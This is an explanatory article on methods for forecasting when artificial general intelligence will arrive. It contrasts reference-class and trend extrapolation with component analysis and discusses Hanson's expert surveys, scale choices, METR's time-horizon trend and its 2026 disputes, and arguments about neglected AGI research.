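# Forecasting artificial general intelligence by extrapolating past progress or by analysing its component problems

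## What the outside view and the inside view are

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do the full range of human intellectual work. Forecasts of when it will arrive, which people in the field call timelines, range from the next few years to the next century and beyond. They differ partly because forecasters use different methods. One forecaster extends a past trend, such as growth in the computing power that developers use to train their largest systems, until it reaches a level that she equates with AGI. Another asks which abilities current systems lack, how hard each one looks to develop and how long the work will take.

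Writers on AI often call extrapolating past progress the "outside view" and analysing the component problems the "inside view". Both terms come from the psychology of judgement, where they had a narrower meaning. Taking the outside view meant forecasting a case from how similar cases turned out, without analysing its details, while taking the inside view meant forecasting it from a model of its details and causes. A curve of AI progress is not a set of similar cases, so the labels fit the dispute over AGI rather badly.

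### What AGI means

When John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in 1955, he meant machines that think, learn and reason the way people do. The field later turned to "narrow AI", programs that each solve one kind of problem, as Voss and Jovanović (2023) recount in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*. By 2001 several researchers wanted to return to the original aim and worked together on a book about it. In 2002 three of them, Ben Goertzel, Shane Legg and Peter Voss, chose "artificial general intelligence" for the title. Voss is describing events he took part in, and his account does not rule out earlier uses of the phrase.

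More definitions have appeared since. Voss and Jovanović define artificial general intelligence as a system that has the general cognitive abilities typical of humans and keeps learning and adapting by itself. They do not require human dexterity or sharp senses. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, define it in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) as systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. A system that did most office work but learned nothing after its training could meet the RAND definition, but it would not meet Voss and Jovanović's.

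Surveys of AI researchers use two stricter terms. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour means that machines could take over every occupation and do it better and more cheaply. Sarma and colleagues call AGI "a family of related concepts", and forecast dates vary widely depending on which concept is used. In one 2023 survey, the median forecast was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labour.

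### Where the two terms come from

*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) distinguishes two kinds of information a forecaster can use. Singular information concerns the case at hand, such as the author, style and plot of a new novel. Distributional information concerns the outcomes of similar cases, such as the sales of other novels. People rely mainly on singular information, even when they have little of it, and give too little weight to distributional information even when it is available. One result is what Kahneman and Tversky called the planning fallacy, in which scientists, writers and engineers keep underestimating how long a job will take despite long experience of missing their own deadlines.

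Part of the explanation is that many unlikely mishaps can together make a delay likely. Builders finish on time only if no delivery comes late, no strike breaks out and the weather stays normal. If there are twenty independent mishaps, each with a 5% chance of happening, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. A planner who goes through the possible troubles of this particular building, which Kahneman and Tversky called the "internal approach", tends to miss this. Under their "external approach", the planner asks only how long such projects usually last, without trying to foresee how the plan might fail.

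Kahneman had by then run into the problem himself. He and Dan Lovallo told the story in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), an early use of the terms "inside view" and "outside view". A forum post, *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, reprints the passage. In 1976 Kahneman was working with a team on a curriculum in judgement and decision-making for Israeli high schools. After about a year he asked everyone to write down, privately, how many months they would need to complete a draft for the Ministry of Education. The answers ranged from 18 to 30 months.

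He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, to recall other teams at the same stage of building a curriculum from scratch. Fox said that about 40% of them had given up and that, as far as he could recall, those that finished had taken seven to ten years. When asked whether this team was better than the others, Fox said he thought it was slightly below average. A few minutes earlier, Fox had written down an estimate in line with everybody else's.

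The team carried on as if nothing had happened and finished eight years later. By then the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and according to Kahneman in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, nobody ever used the textbook. Fox was working from memory, and Kahneman calls the close match between his figures and the outcome "surely a fluke". He claims only that a forecaster can learn roughly where the answer lies from a properly chosen class of past cases, and may find that the inside-view estimate is nowhere near it.

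### What makes a reference class good

A reference class is the set of past cases from which an outside-view forecast takes its frequencies. It should contain many cases, and they should closely resemble the one being forecast, but these two requirements conflict. To predict the sales of a novel, a publisher could look at all hardcover novels, which gives solid statistics about very different books. Books by the same author are the most natural comparison, but the new one may well sell more or fewer copies than any of them. Kahneman and Tversky thought that books on the same topic might be the best compromise.

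The most relevant similarity between cases is not always the most obvious one. Collins's *The outside view* quotes an example from Lovallo and Kahneman (2003) about a manager who plans a plant to make olefins, a group of industrial chemicals, with a new processing technology. Other chemical plants built with new technology may be a better guide than existing olefin plants, the obvious class, because the novelty of the process may affect the outcome more than the product does.

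The details of the case still have a use once the class is in place. Kahneman and Tversky proposed to start from an expert's own estimate and pull it towards the class average, by an amount that depends on how well such estimates have predicted outcomes:

corrected forecast = class average + ρ × (expert's estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between predictions and outcomes. Suppose an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its kind sell 4,000 on average. Given two manuscripts, she can tell which will sell better 80% of the time. That gives a rough ρ of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, and a corrected forecast of 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies. If she had no skill, ρ would be zero and the corrected forecast would be the average of 4,000.

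The two psychologists admitted that nobody had evaluated the procedure systematically and that it will very rarely predict an outcome more extreme than any in the reference class. They accepted this limitation because a forecaster who tries to identify the few exceptional cases will also wrongly label many ordinary cases exceptional. This is reasonable for book sales but much less satisfactory for AGI, where forecasters want to know when something without precedent will happen.

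Where good records exist, the method has become ordinary practice. Collins reports that the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg built a database of large projects and found that cost forecasts were typically out by 44% for rail, 33% for bridges and tunnels and 20% for roads. Planners can use such figures to correct new estimates. In 2005 the American Planning Association encouraged its members to use reference-class forecasting alongside traditional methods, according to *From Nobel Prize to project management*.

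No comparable database exists for AGI. Kahneman and Tversky described some problems, such as predicting the date of an effective cure for leukaemia, as "essentially unique", and said that experts have only singular information to go on in those cases. As a partial remedy, they suggested changing the quantity being compared. Two development projects in different technologies may be impossible to compare by cost but easy to compare by percentage of cost overrun. *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, by the economist Hanson (2005), makes a related suggestion, which is to judge technical change by how long similar innovations took.

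The outside view depends on which past innovations the forecaster counts as similar to AGI. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky answered Hanson that this leads to "reference class tennis". In an example from LessWrong's *Inside Outside View*, one person compares the invention of the internet with that of agriculture and another compares it with television. Both appeal to the outside view, so neither can settle the disagreement. Yudkowsky also observed that the experiments behind the outside view dealt with nearly identical cases, such as a student's Christmas shopping this year and last year. This is a strong objection to using any single class confidently for AGI, but it has less force against a forecaster who tries several classes and reports how far the answers differ.

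### Why a trend is not a reference class

Trend extrapolation extends a measured series forward on the assumption that its past pattern will continue. It relies on the history of one case that is still running, whereas a reference class consists of many finished cases, so the forecaster can count how often they succeeded and how long they took.

The curriculum team knew how many chapters it planned to write and how long the two finished ones had taken, and it projected that pace forward. Kahneman treats this as part of the inside view, and as a mistake. The early chapters were easier than the later ones, commitment was at its peak, and the team could not have predicted the coming divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic troubles from its pace so far. In an example from LessWrong, someone who expects to complete 20% of a project each day, and therefore to finish in five days, is taking the inside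 view. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers also listed "extrapolating trends" among the inside methods in a 2002 review, which Hanson quotes.

The studies of late and over-budget projects support looking up how comparable projects ended, but they don't directly support extending a curve of AI progress. Someone who wants to extend a curve needs separate grounds for expecting it to keep its shape. They could, for example, build a reference class of trends by collecting many past technology curves and counting how often they continued. They could also give a causal reason for this curve to continue, which would be an inside-view argument.

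### One label for many practices

The looser usage had already spread widely when the AI forecaster Kokotajlo (2021) tried to catalogue it in *Taboo “Outside View”*. He made one list of things he had heard people call the outside view and another of things he had heard them call the inside view. He compiled both from memory of conversations with dozens of people, so they are better evidence of how varied the usage was than of how common each use was.

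His outside list includes reference-class forecasting, trend extrapolation, averaging several methods by intuition, adjusting an estimate to offset a suspected bias, deferring to surveys or markets, and citing a prior probability that may be only a hunch. It also includes what he calls the anti-weirdness heuristic, which is to judge a claim probably wrong because it sounds like science fiction. The inside list includes detailed causal models, any model at all, subject expertise, intuitions from imagining a scenario closely, and deference to a few trusted people. It also includes trend extrapolation if the forecaster argues for that particular trend. EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* describes another usage, in which the inside view is what a person concludes alone and the outside view also takes account of the people who disagree.

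Kokotajlo thinks each of the methods has its place, but he objects that a listener who hears "on the outside view, this is unlikely" cannot tell whether the speaker has a dataset or a vague sense that the idea is odd. The phrase also makes guesswork seem more credible, because reference classes have a good reputation from research on forecasting. He guesses that only about 20% of uses involve a reference class. He proposes that people stop using the terms "outside view" and "inside view" and name the method instead.

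Two reviewers of the essay defended the terms. One pointed out that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy", which is no reason to give up those words, and said that asking speakers what they mean would be enough. The other found that the lists reflect a real distinction between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms. Kokotajlo called the first reviewer's milder advice sensible but stood by his own. For AGI forecasts, the milder advice seems sufficient as long as the forecaster says which method produced the date.

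A single forecast can carry either label. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train a transformative AI system, using comparisons with the brain and with evolution, and then extrapolated economic and technical trends to estimate when someone could afford it. Kokotajlo lists her model under both views. He explains that it looks like the inside view when compared with a projection of economic growth, but like the outside view when compared with simply trusting the head of an AI company.

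In a review of timelines, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, classed Cotra's model as inside view because the model uses fine-grained data on computing power and algorithms. Epoch AI classed as outside view a model that estimates what fraction of the necessary discoveries researchers have already made and extends the count in a straight line, although one could also call that an analysis of components. The labels can also mislead readers about the results. Cotra's model had a median date of 2052, while all three models that Epoch AI classed as outside view had medians after 2100. Cotra reached the earlier date largely by extending curves, so a reader who took "outside view" to mean "extends the curve" would wrongly infer that extending curves leads to late dates.

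### Four positions

The participants are easier to sort by what they propose to do. Some extrapolate from past progress because they think a long record is the best evidence available. They distrust detailed accounts of what is missing for much the same reason that Kahneman distrusted his team's plan. Their critics say one should not extrapolate, because few people worked on general intelligence for most of that record and nobody can say which point on a curve corresponds to AGI.

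Many of these critics would analyse the components instead, and derive a date from the abilities still missing, the computing power needed or the steps that remain. They start from lists of cognitive requirements like the one in Voss and Jovanović, which includes learning in real time, forming new concepts and unlearning old knowledge. The last group gives no date, because they think neither past trends nor component analysis can support one. Sarma and colleagues come close to this position. They decline to offer a definitive timeline because such precision "would be misleading", and they advise governments to prepare for a range of possible futures, but they still consider trends in computing power and investment informative.

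## The case for extrapolating from past progress

The case for extrapolation starts with its record against expert judgement. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent years collecting pundits' predictions about politics and found simple trend extrapolation hard to beat, according to a 2013 review of AI forecasting by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). One likely reason is that a long record already includes setbacks that slowed progress, such as funding cuts and wrong turns, so a trend fitted to it allows for them even if the forecaster never lists them. Kahneman's curriculum team projected from two early chapters, a record too short to include many setbacks.

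### Computer chess

AI has one well-documented example, from computer chess. David Levy asked participants in the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship when a program would beat the human world champion. IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997. Of the 43 people whose answers MIRI reports, one named the right year, 13 named a year from 1992 to 1995, 28 named a year from 1998 to 2056, and one said it would never happen. Two thirds were too pessimistic, and eleven of them expected to wait until 2010 or later. The respondents knew the field well, and chess programs had improved steadily for two decades. The inventor Ray Kurzweil extended that trend in a 1990 book and came very close to the right date.

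Chess suits the method unusually well. Programs and people play the same game, so everyone could see what level a program had to reach. MIRI knew of no other software trend that had held so steadily for decades. It argued that forecasting AGI this way would require a measure on which progress is regular and a particular level reliably implies AGI. Chess is also a single case, and people may remember it partly because the extrapolation turned out to be right.

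Computer hardware offers longer trends. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling, and the pattern held for more than 50 years, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026). A forecaster still has to choose which version of the trend to extend. Single-processor speed stopped following the trend in 2004, but the amount of computation a dollar buys kept growing. The writer Vernor Vinge, who had based a 1993 forecast of AI on hardware, later conceded that the hardware might arrive without the software to use it.

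Experts can badly misjudge which problems are hard, which is a reason to distrust forecasts based on a list of component problems. In the early 1920s the mathematician David Hilbert told an audience that they would probably all live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, that some would see a proof of Fermat's last theorem, and that none would see a proof that √2 raised to the power √2 is transcendental. A proof of the third came within a few years. Fermat's last theorem took until 1994, and the Riemann hypothesis is still open. MIRI uses the story to show that mathematical insights are hard to predict. If AGI depends on a few such insights, their unpredictability also makes extrapolation less reliable.

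### Hanson's estimate

In 2012 nobody had a measure of general AI comparable to a chess rating, so Hanson, a former AI researcher, relied on researchers' own judgment in *AI Progress Estimate* (2012). He asked people who had worked in a subfield for 20 years how much of the distance from its starting point to human-level ability it had covered in that time. He put his own area, probabilistic AI, at 5 to 10%. The few colleagues he asked at a conference roughly agreed, and they had not noticed any acceleration.

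If progress continues at a constant rate, the remaining time follows by division:

years remaining = T / f − T

Here T is the period the researcher looks back over and f is the share of the distance covered in it. If the field covered 10% of the distance in 20 years, the whole distance would take 20 / 0.10 = 200 years, leaving 180. At 5%, it would take 400 years, leaving 380. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and possibly many centuries. Tom Davidson also uses the past record, but he starts from how long researchers have tried without success and does not measure progress.

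Hanson kept asking researchers until 2017. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, lists their answers in its *Hanson AI Expert Survey*. The table below adds the time remaining if progress continues at a constant rate.

| Subfield | Researcher | Distance covered in 20 years | Years remaining | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint satisfaction | Boi Faltings | Already past human level | None | Not given |
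| Natural language processing | Claire Cardie | 20% | 80 | Not given |
| Language | Henry Kautz | 10% | 180 | Faster |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan | 10% | 180 | None |
| Constraint reasoning | Francesca Rossi | 10% | 180 | Slower |
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell | 5% | 380 | None |
| Robotics | Jeff Legault | 5% | 380 | Faster |
| Early human vision | Timothy Meese | 5% | 380 | Slower |
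| Computer-assisted training | Wendy Hall | Under 1% | Over 1,980 | Not given |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar | Under 1% | Over 1,980 | Faster |
| Human-understandable explanation | Thore Husfeldt | Under 0.5% | Over 3,980 | Not given |

The answers range from "already done" to nearly four thousand years, and most rows are based on one person's impression. Language processing has since advanced far faster than either of its rows implies. Hanson did guard against one bias. People looking back can define a field around what went well, so he asked them to judge each field as they had conceived it 20 years earlier.

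AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) later repeated the calculation with more data. The median of Hanson's answers implies a wait of 372 years from 2020. This matches a 5% answer given in 2012, which would have left 380 years, eight of which had passed by 2020. AI Impacts then used 107 answers from its own 2016 survey of machine learning researchers, who had looked back over however long they had worked in their subfield. With these answers, the median wait fell to 36 years, which gives a date of 2056.

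Much of the gap comes from differences in how long respondents had worked in their subfield. Answers from researchers with less than ten years' experience implied a wait of 24 years, compared with 86 years for those with at least ten years' experience and 142 years for those with at least 20, though only eight people were in the last group. Newer researchers may overrate the progress they have seen. Alternatively, most of the progress may have been recent, in which case the estimates of more experienced researchers average fast years with slow ones. Two thirds of the 2016 respondents said that progress in their subfield was accelerating, which supports the second explanation.

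When asked directly, respondents to the same survey also gave a median date of 2056 for a 50% chance of HLMI. This agreement adds only limited support, because the same people answered both questions and other wordings of the direct question gave less consistent results. AI Impacts also had to assume that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. If AGI needs nearly all the subfields to reach that level, its arrival date depends on the slowest ones.

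### Linear and logarithmic scales

Hanson's division works only if each year adds about the same amount to whatever the researchers are measuring. If the quantity grows exponentially, the method gives dates that are far too late. Suppose a capability doubles every two years and human level is 1,024 times the starting level. Reaching human level then takes ten doublings, or 20 years. The table shows what an observer would conclude at different points during those 20 years.

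| Years elapsed | Level | Share covered, linear scale | Years remaining by Hanson's division | Share covered, logarithmic scale | Actual years remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.3% | 1,360 | 20% | 16 |
| 10 | 32 | 3% | 320 | 50% | 10 |
| 16 | 256 | 25% | 48 | 80% | 4 |
| 18 | 512 | 50% | 18 | 90% | 2 |

Halfway through the period, an observer using the linear scale sees that 3% of the distance has been covered. Dividing the remaining distance by the average rate of progress so far gives a forecast of another three centuries. The same calculation gives the right answer every time if the observer uses the logarithmic scale, which counts doublings.

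This matters for Hanson's figures. Computing power that doubles every two years grows about a thousandfold in 20 years. If a researcher's 5% meant that a quantity growing at this rate had reached 5% of its human level, then human level would be about 20,000 times the starting level. The quantity would reach it about 29 years after the start, which is nine years after the researcher was asked. An answer of 5% can therefore mean that 380 years remain or that nine do, and nobody asked the researchers which scale they meant.

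The linear reading also implies implausible growth in computing power. Computing power grew about a thousandfold from 1992 to 2012, so progress at "the same rate" for another 372 years assumes that this growth continues as well. The total increase would be 1,000 to the power of 18.6, or about 10^56, which would give researchers vastly more computation than evolution needed to produce human brains. A defender can answer that ideas are the bottleneck, so extra computing power would not help much. That may be right, but it is a claim about what AGI requires rather than an extrapolation. The logarithmic reading has a similar weakness, since it depends on continued exponential growth and companies cannot raise their spending tenfold every year for decades.

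Both readings also assume that AI capability has a meaningful scale, which Lewis (2026) denies in *General capability*. An extra point on an AI benchmark, a standard set of test problems, has no fixed meaning, whereas an extra degree Celsius always means the same amount of extra heat. For some tasks, such as making scientific breakthroughs, any success would be transformative. Lewis accepts that benchmarks can usually rank models, but argues that they cannot show how much better one model is than another or whether progress is speeding up.

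### How METR measures time horizons

The best-known trend in AI is based on human working time, a more natural unit than a test score. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a one-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person an hour, though the model itself may take more or less time.

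*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's summary for general readers, explains that METR chose task length because AI agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many steps together than with single steps. Fox also sets out the three stages of the calculation in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*.

METR first has people with the relevant expertise attempt the tasks and records how long they take. No existing benchmark was both easy enough for early models and hard enough for recent ones, so METR combined three. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes one with 66 small software steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, and another with research problems on which most experts make progress in eight hours.

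Next, METR runs each model on the tasks and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to task length:

log-odds of success = β × log₂(H / t)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, H is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the logarithm is zero and the chance of success is 50%. For example, a model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.6 would complete about 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% would shorten its horizon from 60 minutes to about 12.

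Finally, METR plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates and fits an exponential:

H(d) = H₀ × 2^(d / D)

H₀ is the horizon at the start, d is the number of days since then, and D is the doubling time. The horizon follows a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis.

### The 2026 values and doubling times

GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a horizon of about 30 seconds. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists later horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its public chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

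The estimated doubling time depends on when the trend line starts. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 revision with new tasks, METR estimated it at 89 days for models since 2024 and 131 days for models since 2023. A slower estimate of 207 days is close to the seven months that METR first reported for 2019 to 2025. A horizon that doubles every 89 days grows about 17-fold in a year, compared with 3.4-fold for one that doubles every 207 days.

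Other estimates from the same data fall in between. *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts recent growth at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 110 days, compared with threefold a year before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power, because a company can expand a small part of its budget much faster than the whole. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and his colleague Eli Lifland chose 4.5. They noted that METR's revised data showed a faster trend and that the newest models had stayed on it.

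The latest values are also the least certain. METR acknowledged in its *February 2026 progress report* that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. To locate a model's horizon, METR needs both tasks that the model usually completes and tasks that it usually fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks available, so its confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. In a post that Lee quotes, David Rein of METR stressed how noisy the estimates are. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

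### From 16 hours to a working month

A forecaster who starts from a horizon of 16 hours can estimate when it will reach a working month, or 167 hours. The horizon must grow by a factor of 167 / 16 = 10.4, which takes log₂(10.4) = 3.4 doublings. That is about 300 days, or 10 months, if each doubling takes 89 days, and about 700 days, or 23 months, if each takes 207. Counting from March 2026, when METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview, the horizon would reach a working month in roughly January 2027 or February 2028.

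The required reliability affects the forecast date about as much as the doubling time does. At 80% reliability, METR's chart gives Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of about 4 hours, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). Reaching 167 hours from there takes 5.4 doublings, which is 16 months at the fast rate and 37 months at the slow one. An error in the starting value changes the date less. If the true horizon was 8 hours instead of 16, the date would be one doubling later, or three to seven months.

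These are dates for a one-month horizon on tasks like METR's. What horizon would count as AGI is a separate dispute.

### Whether a straight line is justified

After METR published the chart in 2025, sceptics objected that nothing justifies drawing a straight line through its points. The chart had few points, and no theory of how AI systems learn implies that horizons should grow exponentially. The sceptics also suspected that the line joined two different trends. The horizons of ordinary language models seemed to level off at a few minutes, and then reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, raised them again. METR's choice of software tasks also affected the slope, which would have been flatter if the chart had included chess and Go, because programs had long outperformed people at games that last for hours.

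Defenders of the trend accept that no theory predicts it. They mainly reply that many technology trends, such as Moore's law, have lasted for decades without one. They also dispute that progress levelled off, because two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, had time horizons of 18 and 28 minutes, compared with 9 minutes for the earlier GPT-4o. They think reasoning models add a second way to make progress, which is a reason to expect faster growth and does not discredit the trend.

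Some forecasters expect progress to outpace the past trend because AI will speed up AI research. Sceptics point out that this replaces extrapolation with a theory about research, and argue that if AI assistants were already helping, the trend should include that help. Defenders answer that the assistants of 2025 were not yet useful enough to affect the trend much, and that later ones will be. That answer is reasonable, but it relies on an inside-view argument.

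Progress in the year after February 2025 exceeded the extrapolated trend, which answers part of the objection. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about one hour that February. With a doubling time of 207 days, the best model a year later should have had a horizon of about 3.4 hours. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and even the lower end of the interval, 5 hours, is above the trend. This favours extrapolation over the view that the trend would soon stall, but it also shows that the slope was not constant.

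The faster growth may not extend to other kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports acceleration on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. Companies have focused their training on these subjects, and computers can check the answers. A fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no comparable acceleration, although Epoch AI had too little early data on it to be confident.

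### Disputes since October 2026

Equal steps on METR's scale may not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through the easier range between GPT-4 and o1, so the trend line probably exaggerates progress in 2023 and 2024. This problem does not affect the later rise from 40 minutes to 12 hours.

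Errors in the human times could also affect the trend. METR averages the times of successful human attempts at each task and treats the result as exact. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for failed attempts and for tasks that no person completed, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less certain than the doubling time. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or between 107 and 249 days in a forecast. Such an error would not change the slope, because it multiplies all the human times by the same number. The slope could be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this.

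METR has also extended its test to include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites an article in MIT Technology Review. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker at work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

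These results support part of an earlier criticism by Witkin, who argued in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks were too artificial and the sample of human workers too small and biased. METR itself had listed several ways its tasks differ from real ones, including automatic scoring and the absence of other agents to work with or against.

Naam makes a more direct comparison using records from inside AI companies. He calculates that AI agents reach 80% success on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Horizons projected from METR's data are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. Part of the gap arises because METR's times are those of generally skilled programmers, and a specialist in the particular field may be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of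 three or four unexplained.

Naam adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections implied. But success on longer tasks rose quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October it rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March. At these modest success rates, the task length they could manage more than doubled in seven months, at least as fast as METR's slow trend. Whether the same company's records show slow or fast growth thus depends on the reliability a forecaster requires.

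The most consequential dispute is over whether progress has already accelerated. On 5 November METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on the company's own capability index, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but stressed that this share was very uncertain. Naam cites a rule of thumb that every five points on Epoch AI's similar index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. If a comparable rule holds for Anthropic's index, improving 1.9 times as fast would nearly halve the doubling time.

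Forecasters drew very different conclusions. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, wrote that some of the evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". She also called for much more and better evidence. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could be read as a steady trend with a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, but he thinks the unreleased models that METR included rule this out.

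METR cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, think that rising spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain much of it. Outsiders cannot check who is right, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful before the report was published.

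## Whether a neglected field's past says anything about its future

Hanson's survey and other forecasts based on AI's past pace treat slow progress as a sign that AGI is hard. This makes sense only if people were trying to build it. If a field has few workers and little money, progress may be slow for that reason alone, and the pace could change when more people work on it. Some critics of extrapolation therefore give the past record little weight.

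### Missing effort and a missing idea

Voss and Jovanović blame a lack of effort. They say that tens of thousands of people do AI research but only a tiny number work directly on AGI. They count work as direct only if it completes an identified step in a detailed plan for building AGI. Very little research meets this standard, and they explicitly exclude generative AI, which produces text or images. Academics need publications, companies need impressive demonstrations, and most people try to beat existing benchmarks. Even projects that set out to build AGI tend to drift from that goal, because programmers get results fastest by solving a problem themselves and coding in the solution.

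Voss and Jovanović also complain of bad theory. In short, they argue that no project has yet combined the right approach with enough money. Voss has an interest in this diagnosis, since he works at the company AIGO.ai and the paper recommends a design by him and Jovanović.

In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in shortened form, the physicist David Deutsch makes the stronger claim that the field had made "no progress whatever" in six decades. He wrote that nobody in 2012 was any better at programming an AGI than Alan Turing would have been. He is sure that AGI is possible, because the laws of physics allow a general-purpose computer to simulate any physical object, including a brain, given enough time and memory. He thinks researchers lack a philosophical understanding of how people create new explanations, and he looks for it in Karl Popper's account of knowledge, in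 which people make conjectures and then criticise them. He thinks that people who build machines to turn experiences and rewards into ideas are working in a different field.

If Voss and Jovanović are right, a well-funded project with a sound plan could make quick progress, but on Deutsch's view more money and staff will achieve nothing until somebody has the missing idea. That idea could come next year or in two hundred years. He doesn't conclude that AGI is far away, because he thinks a single idea may be enough. Humans can create explanations and apes cannot, so he reasons that whatever makes the difference must lie in the small number of genetic differences between humans and chimpanzees, and therefore cannot be very complicated.

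### What follows if few people tried

The decades without AGI are evidence that it is hard only to the extent that people were trying to build it, so if few people tried, the evidence is weak. However, this gives no reason to think that AGI is easy. A forecaster who disregards this record is left with her earlier beliefs, and she may have had good reasons to expect a long wait.

The neglect may be a sign that the problem is hard. McCarthy expected success within a few months, and according to Voss and Jovanović, researchers turned to narrow AI because the original goal proved much harder. Their decision to give up after trying is some evidence of that difficulty. Others kept working on cognitive architectures, which are designs meant to contain all the essential structures of a mind, but over several decades these projects have not shown enough commercial promise to attract much money. Their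 supporters can reply that the projects stalled because they were underfunded. It is hard to tell from the outside whether lack of money caused a project's failure or resulted from it.

The argument also applies mainly to forecasts that infer how hard AGI is from the time already spent on it. It does little to weaken extrapolations of METR's time horizons, which measure what recent, heavily funded systems can do.

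### Which research counts as effort

A count of past effort on AGI could include either only work intended to build it or all work that contributed to it. Most engineers who made faster chips were not trying to build AGI, but Voss and Jovanović infer from ChatGPT's success that hardware may no longer be a major bottleneck. If so, chip engineers removed an obstacle to AGI without intending to, and research on translation or image recognition may have done the same.

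Davidson (2021) counts more broadly in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. He treats the whole field as an attempt at AGI from 1956, the year he gives for its founding at Dartmouth College. The proposal for the Dartmouth meeting aimed at machines that could use language, form concepts and improve themselves. Davidson also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that human-level AI had always been the field's goal.

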